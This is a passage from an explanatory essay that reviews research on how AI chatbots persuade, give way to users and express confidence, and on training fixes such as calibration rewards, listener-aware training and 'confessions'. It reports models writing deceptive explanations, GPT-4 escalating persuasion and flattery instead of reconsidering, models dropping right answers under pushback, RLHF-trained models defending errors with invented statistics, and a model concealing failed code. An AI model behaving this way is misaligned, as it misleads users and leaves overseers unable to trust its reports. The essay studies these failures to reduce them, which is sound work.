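In that study, the model's arguments supported whatever answer it had happened to give. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) deliberately had a model write explanations for false verdicts. They asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI then called each one true or false, and was wrong about half the time, after which people could revise their rating. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason, which the early model GPT-3 had produced by completing a sentence such as "This is TRUE because".

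False verdicts changed beliefs more when they came with explanations, raising belief in false headlines and lowering belief in true ones. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations, perhaps partly because people already leaned towards the truth on many items, so an honest explanation had less room to move them. The quiz takers whom Claude tried to persuade were in a similar position.

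GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each headline, and the researchers used a ranking procedure to pick the most relevant and least repetitive, so the experiment tested deceptive explanations at close to their best. One of the published examples has its labels reversed. It labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If the experiment used those labels, anyone persuaded by the "deceptive" explanation learned something true.

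People found an explanation less credible when the verdict did not follow from it, but a high score on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect them from being misled. This suggests that readers are better at noticing a bad step in an argument than a false premise. Suppose a chatbot writes, "It opened in 1930, because the two halves of the arch met that year." An attentive reader may object that joining the arch does not finish the road. If the chatbot writes, "It opened in 1930, because the first trams crossed that August," the reasoning is fine, but only someone who knows the history or looks it up can tell that the trams are invented.

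### Objecting to an answer

In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes what happened when consultants at the Boston Consulting Group pointed out problems they saw in GPT-4's answers. Steven Randazzo and colleagues gave the consultants a case about a fictitious clothing company and asked them to recommend one of its brands for investment. The researchers logged the chats and sorted the model's replies by the means of persuasion they used.

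When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other information to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In some replies, it blamed the consultant for the confusion ("it seems you did not provide any financial data"). MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that adding large volumes of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

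Users could easily mistake these replies for concessions. Some consultants received the reply "You are correct in your assessment" from GPT-4, followed by the same recommendation they had questioned. A user who takes such a reply as a sign that the model has reconsidered may trust the second answer more than the first, although only the wording and the amount of data have changed.

Accounts of the study's size differ. Walsh gives 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from the training company Skills4Good AI, also gives 244 and reports that they made 132 attempts to check or challenge the model's work. These figures would be consistent if all 244 consultants used GPT-4, averaging about 18 prompts each, and only 72 challenged it. The findings about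 objections would then come from 132 exchanges, or about 3% of the prompts.

Downes (2026) raises two objections to the study. The first is that it used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Newer models can also stand by an answer when people object, as ChatGPT's voice mode and Gemini 3 did, but those incidents don't show how often this happens.

Downes also doubts that the business case has a correct answer, and says that a student might reasonably defend a recommendation against a professor. Graders who used this case in a larger experiment did mark recommendations as right or wrong, and human graders and GPT-4 gave the same mark over 95% of the time. That agreement shows the marking key was easy to apply, but not that every other recommendation was indefensible. If some of the consultants' objections were weak, GPT-4 was right to keep its conclusion in those cases, and only the way it defended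 the conclusion was at fault.

### Giving way

According to the newsletter, GPT-4 escalated instead of correcting itself in response to all 132 challenges. That would be remarkable, because other models often give way when a user contradicts them, even when their answer was right. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical figures. When a model answered correctly, they sent it a second message in favour of a wrong answer. Some messages simply stated the wrong answer or said that the user was very sure of it. Others appealed to the user's beliefs, to authority or to what other people thought.

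The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong answer.

| Model | Plain statement | Strong conviction | Average of all five messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 58.4% | 42.1% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 42.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 68.1% | 23.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 9.1% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 31.3% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

These are not the strongest current models, but people used models of this kind widely in 2026. The messages contained no new evidence, and the image that showed the right answer was still available, so every switch was a mistake. A plain statement worked best on four of the five models, while a show of conviction was among the least effective messages. People responded somewhat similarly in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, where flat replies changed beliefs the most.

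Models don't seem to have a general tendency to stick to what they have already written. Islam and colleagues also ran a version of their test in which the user's wrong answer came with the question, before the model had answered. Compared with that version, Grok 4.2 was much firmer after it had given its own answer, and its average fell from 36.9% to 10.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less firm, and its average rose from 40.1% to 51.2%. So a user can't assume that a chatbot that defended one answer will defend the next.

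The models' working often changed along with their answers. When the researchers restored the original working on the mathematical questions and let the models answer again, the models returned to 79.2% of the answers they had abandoned. The wrong answers therefore seem to have followed from working that the models had changed to fit the user's claim. If a user persuades a chatbot to accept a mistake and then asks for its reasons, those reasons will probably support the mistake, and the user may take them for independent confirmation.

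A model can also give in to a user by becoming vague. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three Chinese models on 12,165 yes-or-no questions based on real searches. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". In one version, the user added a false belief, such as "I believe the answer is No". DeepSeek-V3.2, with its reasoning switched off, changed 12.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and another 18.4% to "uncertain".

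The overall share of right answers fell much less, by at most 5.2 percentage points in any of the six combinations of model and reasoning setting. For DeepSeek, many wrong or uncertain answers must have become right, even though the user had argued for the wrong side. A test that reported only overall accuracy would have missed most of these changes. A user who believes something false can also take "uncertain" as partial agreement. The model has then missed a chance to correct the user, but a marker would not count this as an error.

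Reasoning made all three models less likely to retreat from a right answer to "uncertain". But when they had been uncertain to begin with, it made them more likely to adopt the user's false belief, and Qwen-Plus did so in 56.1% of such cases. Extra reasoning does not protect a model from a user's false belief if the model uses that belief as a premise.

### Why neither firmness nor flexibility is enough

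Developers might train models to yield more if GPT-4 was too stubborn, or to yield less if the models in the later studies were too compliant. But making models generally more or less firm only reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. RLHF may encourage both faults.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. Users object to 5% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and when they object to a wrong answer, they propose the correct one. That makes 45 mistaken objections and 30 sound ones. If the chatbot always yields, it corrects 30 errors but replaces 45 right answers with wrong ones. Always yielding is therefore worse here than never yielding, even though users are six times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one.

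If the chatbot were right only 70% of the time, the same users would make 35 mistaken objections and 90 sound ones. Never yielding would leave 90 errors, compared with 35 for always yielding. A rule that suits questions about famous bridges could therefore be wrong for questions about obscure footbridges.

A chatbot that can tell sound objections from mistaken ones does better in both cases. If it accepts 80% of the sound objections and 10% of the mistaken ones, it is left with about 10 errors among the 75 disputed answers in the first case and about 21 among the 125 in the second. Researchers need to measure both rates to judge how a model responds to criticism. Islam and colleagues made only mistaken objections, so Grok 4.2 could have done well either by judging the objections correctly or by rejecting objections regardless of merit. A study that challenged only wrong answers would favour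 a model that accepted every objection.

The same arithmetic shows how much an objection should lower a model's confidence. Before anyone objects, an answer in the first example has a 10% chance of being wrong. After an objection that gives no reason, the chance is 30 in 75, or 40%. A well-calibrated chatbot should become much less confident in its date but still rate it as more likely right than wrong. If the user repeats the objection without adding anything, the 40% should hardly change.

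A specific piece of evidence should count for more. Suppose users quote a guidebook against 10% of the chatbot's wrong answers but only 0.2% of its right ones, because a guidebook seldom contradicts a correct date. Of 1,000 answers, they would dispute about 10 wrong ones and two right ones this way, so a disputed answer would have about an 85% chance of being wrong. The chatbot should then change its answer, or look the date up if it can. If it changes its answer because of the guidebook, it should say so, so that the user knows the new answer is no more reliable than the guidebook.

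By this standard, GPT-4's replies to the consultants and the withdrawn answers that Islam and colleagues recorded have the same fault, because the change in the model's output depended little on whether the objection was sound. GPT-4's replies contained more persuasion as the challenges continued, and the other models gave up answers after messages that contained no evidence.

Models may have better judgement than they show in conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a study of how models respond to rebuttals, notes earlier research showing that models pick the better of two answers more reliably when they see both at once than when a user argues for one of them in a chat. This suggests a test. Suppose a chatbot answers 1930 and the user argues for 1932. If the model prefers 1932 when it sees both cases side by side, but defends 1930 against the user, then something about the conversation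 is overriding its assessment of the evidence.

Telling a model to judge independently does not reliably stop it from agreeing with users' false beliefs. Liu, Li and colleagues repeated their false-belief questions with instructions to assess the facts and not accommodate the user. Qwen-Plus gave more right answers, gaining 7.2 points with reasoning on. DeepSeek and Doubao did not improve, and with reasoning off, both changed a substantial number of right answers to "uncertain". The instructions reduced some kinds of false agreement, but partly by making the models less willing to commit to an answer. They could also make a model ignore correct objections, which a good adviser should accept.

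### Telling a model the right answer

A user can go further than objecting and state the correct answer as fact. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, did this with six models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers to "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Lee asked the models to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and hesitant, and most of the models often attributed it to an adult.

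In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and genders and asked the model to explain its choices. Only four of the explanations blamed the text or the set-up, and three of those came from DeepSeek V4. In some sessions the model had made no mistake. When Lee gave the models no background about the texts, for example, they matched all three answers correctly in 83 of 219 sessions. If the proportion was similar elsewhere, models blamed the text or the set-up in about 1% of the sessions where they had made a mistake.

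This is very different from GPT-4's behaviour with the consultants, but so was the situation. The consultants raised doubts about a recommendation that GPT-4 could still argue for, whereas Lee told the models the correct answer and asked what had led them to theirs. There is also little to argue for in a guess at somebody's age from a few sentences. Lee found the excuses by searching for set phrases, so the count may have missed some worded differently.

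The models that gave good explanations did not necessarily have good judgement. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical of the six. It began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, and in 68 it used a word such as "stereotype", often about its own reasoning. When it had no background about the texts, it was also the least accurate model, matching 23% of the answers correctly where guessing would give 33%, and the most confident, averaging 88%. Claude Fable 5, which matched 94% correctly, mentioned stereotypes in only 18 of 96 explanations, though it had fewer mistakes to explain.

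Each session started afresh, so nothing a model wrote in one could affect the next. Lee therefore does not claim that the models failed to learn from their mistakes. Lee suggests showing a model the answers again in a new order within the same conversation, to test whether its explanation changes what it does.

A further test would be to tell the models false ages. Lee always told them the truth, so a model that recognised its mistake would have looked the same as one that agreed with whatever the user said. The results from Islam and colleagues make the second possibility hard to dismiss. If a model made a correct match, was told it was wrong, and then explained its stereotyping just as fluently, its confession would be no better as evidence than GPT-4's apologies.

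## Training choices that make errors more or less persuasive

A model can learn in training to defend a wrong date or to abandon a right one. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust its weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If answers score higher when they sound sure or convince the person rating them, the model will produce more such answers, whether or not they are true.

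### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. If a model has a 30% chance of being right about the date of an obscure footbridge, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so the model should guess. The same is true even when the chance is 1 in 365, as with a birthday picked at random. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

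Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so a test that favours guessing also affects the next model.

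The same researchers showed how accuracy scores can discourage a simple way to reduce errors. They had four models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold the answer if the two replies disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, and right answers from 49% to 42%. Many users would welcome that change, but GPT-5 would score lower on a leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also made fewer errors and lost accuracy.

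This shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much guessing it causes. A model may invent an answer because it lacks the fact, or because training has rewarded it for always answering. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them experimentally.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right and *L* the deduction if it is wrong. On average, answering then scores

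*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*,

and abstaining scores zero. Answering pays when *p* / (1 − *p*) is greater than *L*. An examiner who wants answering to pay only above some confidence *t* should therefore set

*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence. A negative figure means that the model should abstain.

| Threshold *t* | Deduction *L* | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
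|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The first version of the paper mistakenly gave the deduction for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. With that deduction, answering improves the expected score whenever confidence is above 67%. The later version corrects the deduction to 3.

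The condition for answering is the same as the earlier condition for persuasion to benefit users, with *L* in place of *k*. The deduction should therefore match the harm of a false belief relative to the benefit of a true one.

School examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the deduction, so that one model can do well at any deduction by answering fewer questions when it is larger. If the deduction is hidden, a model that guesses when unsure will do well when it is small, and a model that declines to answer will do well when it is large. The ranking then depends on a choice that the models cannot adjust to.

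Telling two OpenAI models to guess when unsure changed which one got more questions right. When the questions did not mention scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the instructions said to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.2% right. GPT-5-mini's lower score without those instructions was therefore due to fewer guesses, not less knowledge.

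These figures also indicate how selectively GPT-5-mini declined questions. Declining removed about 73% of the wrong answers it would otherwise have given and about 27% of the right ones. This ratio of nearly three to one is well below the eight to one estimated from the earlier comparison with o4-mini. The new estimate is probably more reliable because it compares a model with itself.

However, stating a deduction for wrong answers does not make models cautious enough. The four leading models abstained more as the deduction grew, but with deductions of three and nine points they all scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. Withholding answers when two replies disagreed raised their scores at every deduction, so the models' output contained useful information that their ordinary answers did not reflect.

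Other tests that stated a penalty for wrong answers have had mixed results. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) tested two open models that process images and text. Even when a wrong answer lost four points and the instructions said to answer only above 80% confidence, the models answered more than 98% of the questions. About 18% of those answers were wrong, so the models averaged only about 0.1 points per answer.

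*Efficiency Hallucination* (2026) tested models on speeding up computer code, with a stated threshold of 90%. Without a penalty, the models edited the code every time, even when there was nothing to gain. With the penalty, they left the code alone in 44.4% of the cases where there was nothing to gain (53% for the Claude and GPT models and 27% for Gemini), and they never declined when a real improvement was possible.

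Developers can also train models to answer only when their confidence meets a stated threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained Qwen3 models this way and tested them on hard mathematics problems. As the threshold rose, their rate of wrong answers fell faster than that of leading models without this training. The rate reached zero at a threshold of 100%, though a model can achieve that by declining every question.

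*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists several other training methods that distinguish between right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It adds that developers still mostly evaluate the resulting models with tests that count abstentions as failures, so a model that has learned to decline sensibly can look worse than one that has not.

Tests that state a confidence threshold and a penalty for wrong answers also differ from ordinary use, where people rarely specify that a wrong answer would be, say, nine times as bad as a right one would be good. A chatbot has to infer the stakes from the conversation, and a model could be poor at this even if it passed every test that stated the penalty.

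### What human raters reward

RLHF relies on people's judgements, which are easier to sway than a check against an answer key. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors from the people who rate models. They gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each reply. The researchers checked a sample of the replies more carefully themselves.

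| Style of reply | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors in the assertive replies than in any other style, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers checked only 300 replies across five styles, so their percentages are rough, but the gap for assertive replies is too large to attribute to chance.

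Raters gave assertive replies higher marks for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. The tone may not have caused the higher marks, because better replies may also sound more assertive. But of the faults the researchers studied, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality mark the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training a model on such marks can teach it to answer when it should abstain, as training on ordinary test scores can.

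Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model when raters judged the two equally good. The models differed in other ways too, so RLHF may not have been the cause. The comparison does show that a model can sound less assertive and still be rated as highly.

### When training improves the defence

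Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests.

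The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model (a program that imitates human ratings). One reward model was based on judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming they had too few human ratings, so they imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. The table compares the evaluators' judgements before and after this training.

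| Task and source of reward | All outputs misjudged | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

After training, evaluators approved the model's outputs 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but the outputs were correct hardly any more often. In one of the question-answering tests, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than guessing at random. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so they had not become careless. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds rather than 540.

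The trained models had become better at defending errors. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one example, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Programs written after training were harder to read, and wrong ones more often passed evaluators' tests. One wrong program that passed those tests passed only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set but failed an evaluator's first test.

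Jones and colleagues told their adviser to be as persuasive as possible, which makes their results hard to apply to ordinary chatbots. Wen and colleagues gave no such instruction, but their models became more misleading because training rewarded whatever won approval. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the model gave more of them, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate.

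Wen and colleagues trained small models, with seven billion parameters, that are now old. Developers of current models combine human ratings with many other rewards, so the size of the effect today is unknown. The faults persist, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini often gave up right answers when users contradicted them, and OpenAI reportedly found in tests that GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failed code more often. Neither result shows that human ratings caused these faults.

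### A penalty for misjudged confidence

Rewarding true correctness removes the incentive to please a rater, but it can still produce overconfidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with one point for each right answer and none for each wrong one. Each question required combining facts from two paragraphs, but for many questions the researchers had removed one or both. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 40 to 46 percentage points.

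The researchers then tried a different reward. The model states a confidence *q* with each answer. It earns one point if the answer is right and, right or wrong, loses the square of the gap between *q* and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

- A wrong answer stated at 90% loses 0.9² = 0.81 points.
- A wrong answer stated at 30% loses 0.3² = 0.09 points.
- A right answer stated at 90% earns 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 points.
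- A right answer stated at 30% earns 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 points.

A confident error therefore costs nine times as much as a tentative one, but understating confidence in a right answer costs something too. To see why honest reporting is best, suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being right. Its average reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*²,

which simplifies to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

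The second term penalizes any difference between the model's stated confidence, *q*, and its true chance of being right, *p*, and is zero only when the two are equal. If a guess has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 points on average, while stating 90% loses 0.27. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is *p*², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

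The reward has to include the point for a correct answer. With the penalty alone, a model would lose nothing by giving a certainly wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, while an answer with a 70% chance of being right, honestly reported as 70%, would lose 0.21 points on average. Adding the point raises the honest answer's average to 0.49 and leaves the wrong answer at zero. The extra point isn't enough with a logarithmic penalty, which forecasters also use. An honest answer at 50% would then average −0.19, so a certainly wrong answer at 0% would still score better.

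On the questions used for training, the new reward cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the ordinary reward. On the six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points instead of 46, and accuracy was 56.2% instead of 53.9%. When the researchers trained on mathematics problems, the gap on those problems fell from 26 points to 10, and accuracy was almost the same.

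Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the gap only from 37 points to 34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The model trained with the new reward had a gap of 9 points without the analysis. Adding the analysis helped, but it lengthened the average reply from 113 tokens to 249.

In one version of the method, the researchers showed the model 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty before the main training on mathematics. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. The researchers suggest that training on the examples may have erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

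Many errors were still hard to spot despite good calibration. On the training questions, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a lower stated confidence than a randomly chosen right one rose from 50% to 69%, which is useful but far from perfect. On unfamiliar subjects, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

Damani and colleagues report no tests with human readers. Their method produces a number, so readers can benefit only if a chatbot shows them the number or turns it into suitable words. The method also leaves the model answering every question. *CalibraRL* (2026) combines a similar penalty with a reward for abstaining, and applies both to questions that a model answers from retrieved documents. Removing either the penalty or the reward made the model's answers less precise and less truthful.

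### Training against a listener

A model can give accurate confidence numbers and still write persuasive errors, because people respond to the whole reply. Listener-aware training makes the reward depend on how a listener responds. The best-known method is LACIE, which Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues published in 2024. It uses two models, a speaker and a listener. As Damani and colleagues describe it, the speaker's reward depends on how confident the listener seems in the speaker's answers. The listener accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the answer key, and training favours replies that led it to accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

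Listener-aware training differs most clearly from ordinary RLHF when a chatbot defends a wrong answer. Suppose the chatbot wrongly says that the bridge opened in 1930 and adds the story about the tolls. In ordinary RLHF, a rater who believes the story gives the reply a high mark, so the model learns to give similar replies. Listener-aware training penalizes the same reply because the listener believed it. "Perhaps 1930, but check a guidebook" scores better because it lets the listener reject the date.

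Unlike most work on calibration, LACIE included a test with people, who accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones. If they had been accepting 60 of every 100 errors, they would now accept about 32. This helps users regardless of how harmful false beliefs are, because they lose almost no true beliefs. The trained model hedged more, and when it was right it tended to sound authoritative or add details. It also declined to answer more often, mainly when it would probably have been wrong.

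The result comes from trivia questions and 2024 models. The training relies on a simulated listener, which may respond to cues that people miss or fail to respond to things that persuade people, so a model could learn to score well with it without helping human readers. The training also needs questions with known answers, and if the answer key contains a common misconception, the model will learn to state it convincingly.

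Another approach uses no listener and instead changes the reward model, the program that stands in for human raters during training. According to Damani and colleagues, Jixuan Leng and colleagues (2025) included stated confidence when they trained this model. This addresses the raters' preference for assertive answers more directly, but an improvement in the reward model is not evidence that users would catch more errors.

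### Feedback on self-assessment

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim to make a model's words match its internal confidence. "Metacognitive" means able to monitor one's own thinking, which here means predicting one's own performance. Two of the researchers, Gabrielle Liu and Arman Cohan, also wrote the study that found that models' hedging phrases changed meaning from one subject to another.

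The model answers the same question several times and attaches a confidence figure to each sentence. The researchers estimate the model's internal confidence in a sentence from how well the answers agree. They score each answer for faithfulness, meaning how close the stated figures are to the internal ones, and for accuracy, calibration against the truth and following the required format. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

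The new element is that the model also predicts what share of its confidence figures are faithful. If its prediction is *F* and the true share is *G*, the researchers calculate

*Z* = 1 − (*F* − *G*)².

For answers with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + *Z*. If the model predicts 90% and the true share is 60%, *Z* is 0.91 and this part of the signal nearly doubles. If the model predicts 0% and the true share is 80%, *Z* is 0.36 and it grows by only 36%. Training therefore favours faithful answers most when the model has also judged its own faithfulness well. A second model then rewrites the answers, replacing the figures with hedges of matching strength.

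The researchers measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 over ten sets of questions. The table gives their results before the rewriting step.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same rewards, no self-assessment | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | None added | 0.54 | 55% |
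| Qwen3 8B | Same rewards, no self-assessment | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | With self-assessment | 0.83 | 57% |

Rewriting the figures as words left faithfulness almost unchanged, at 0.82 and 0.83. Both small models scored higher than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even though the larger models had special instructions for expressing uncertainty. The larger models were still much more accurate, at 69% and 78%.

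Qwen3 8B's accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers chose the training examples. They took half from the examples on which the model rated its own faithfulness highest and half from those with the lowest ratings. When they chose examples at random instead, Llama's accuracy stayed at 41%, but Qwen3 8B's was only 23%, even though its faithfulness reached 0.76. A developer who looked only at faithfulness could easily miss that loss of accuracy.

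Faithfulness also differs from truth, since a model can be consistently wrong. Adding self-assessment to Llama's training made its words more faithful, but its internal confidence matched its accuracy less well.

People in this study judged only the style of the new hedging, rating how varied, natural, helpful and suitable it was. They preferred it to the hedging from an earlier training method in 95% to 98% of comparisons. Nobody tested whether it led readers to reject more wrong answers or fewer right ones. Raters' preferences are weak evidence on that point, as Hosking and colleagues showed.

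### Rewarding the admission of mistakes

A model can also learn to report its faults separately from its answer. In December 2025 OpenAI described a method called "confessions", in which the model, after answering, writes a report on request about whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and the report does not affect the reward for the answer. If admitting a mistake lowered that reward, training would teach the model to hide mistakes.

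OpenAI tried this on GPT-5 Thinking, using tests designed to provoke misbehaviour such as false claims, ignored instructions and attempts to cheat on tasks. On average across the tests, the model misbehaved without confessing in only 4.4% of cases. The training did not noticeably harm the main answers, but it did not aim to make them less persuasive, so a user who never sees the confession may read the same confident error as before. The published tests measured whether the confessions were honest, but not whether they helped readers.

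Confessions should work best when the model has some internal sign of its error, as when it reports that all tests pass after its code has failed. A model that learned a false date from its training text has no such sign, so it has no error to report. Confessions could still help when a model argues for a wrong answer, as Wen and colleagues found, if the model can report that it invented the statistics in its argument.

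The usefulness of a confession also depends on how often the model confesses to mistakes it didn't make. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and admits a mistake in 70 of the wrong ones. If it also wrongly confesses to a mistake in 5% of the 900 right answers, it will make 115 confessions, about 61% of them true. At 20%, it will make 250 confessions, only 28% of them true. A model that has learned to please its users might well confess too readily, so developers need to test confessions on right answers as well as wrong ones.

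## How answers can be worded and presented so that errors are caught

If a chatbot hedged every answer, people would believe fewer of its errors, but they would also reject more of its right answers. Two numbers therefore matter when a developer changes how answers look or sound: how far the change lowers people's acceptance of wrong answers, *w*, and how far it lowers their acceptance of right ones, *r*. As before, let *p* be the share of answers that are right and *k* the harm of a false belief relative to the benefit of a true one. The change does more good than harm when

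*k* × (1 − *p*) × *w* > *p* × *r*.

If answers are 90% accurate and a false belief does as much harm as a true one does good, a change in how answers are presented is worth making only when *w*, the increase in the share of wrong answers people reject, is more than nine times *r*, the increase in the share of right answers they reject. For a lawyer who loses nine times as much from a false belief as she gains from a true one (*k* = 9), *w* only has to be larger than *r* at the same accuracy. A change that makes people reject more errors without rejecting more right answers is worth making at any accuracy.

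### Hedges when people can check

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, came close to finding such a change. They gave 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot search chatbot, four of which were right. Everyone could search the web, and the chatbot's answers came with links. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like"). The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from how often people answered correctly.

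| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% |

First-person hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 percentage points, apparently without lowering acceptance of right ones. This breakdown was exploratory, but the main analysis supports it. Overall accuracy rose from 63.9% without hedges to 72.8% with first-person ones. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance.

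The result is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people said they had used their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Someone who checks a right answer will usually end up accepting it, so hedging a right answer does little harm beyond the time spent checking.

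People without a chatbot got 74.2% right, slightly more than any other group, but only because this chatbot was wrong half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had responded the same way, they would have got about 77% right without it, 83% with unhedged answers and 86% with first-person hedges.

First-person hedges also lowered people's average rating of how much they would want to rely on the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Impersonal hedges had no such effect. A company that wants to keep its users may therefore avoid first-person hedges, even though they protect users better.

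### Hedges when people cannot check

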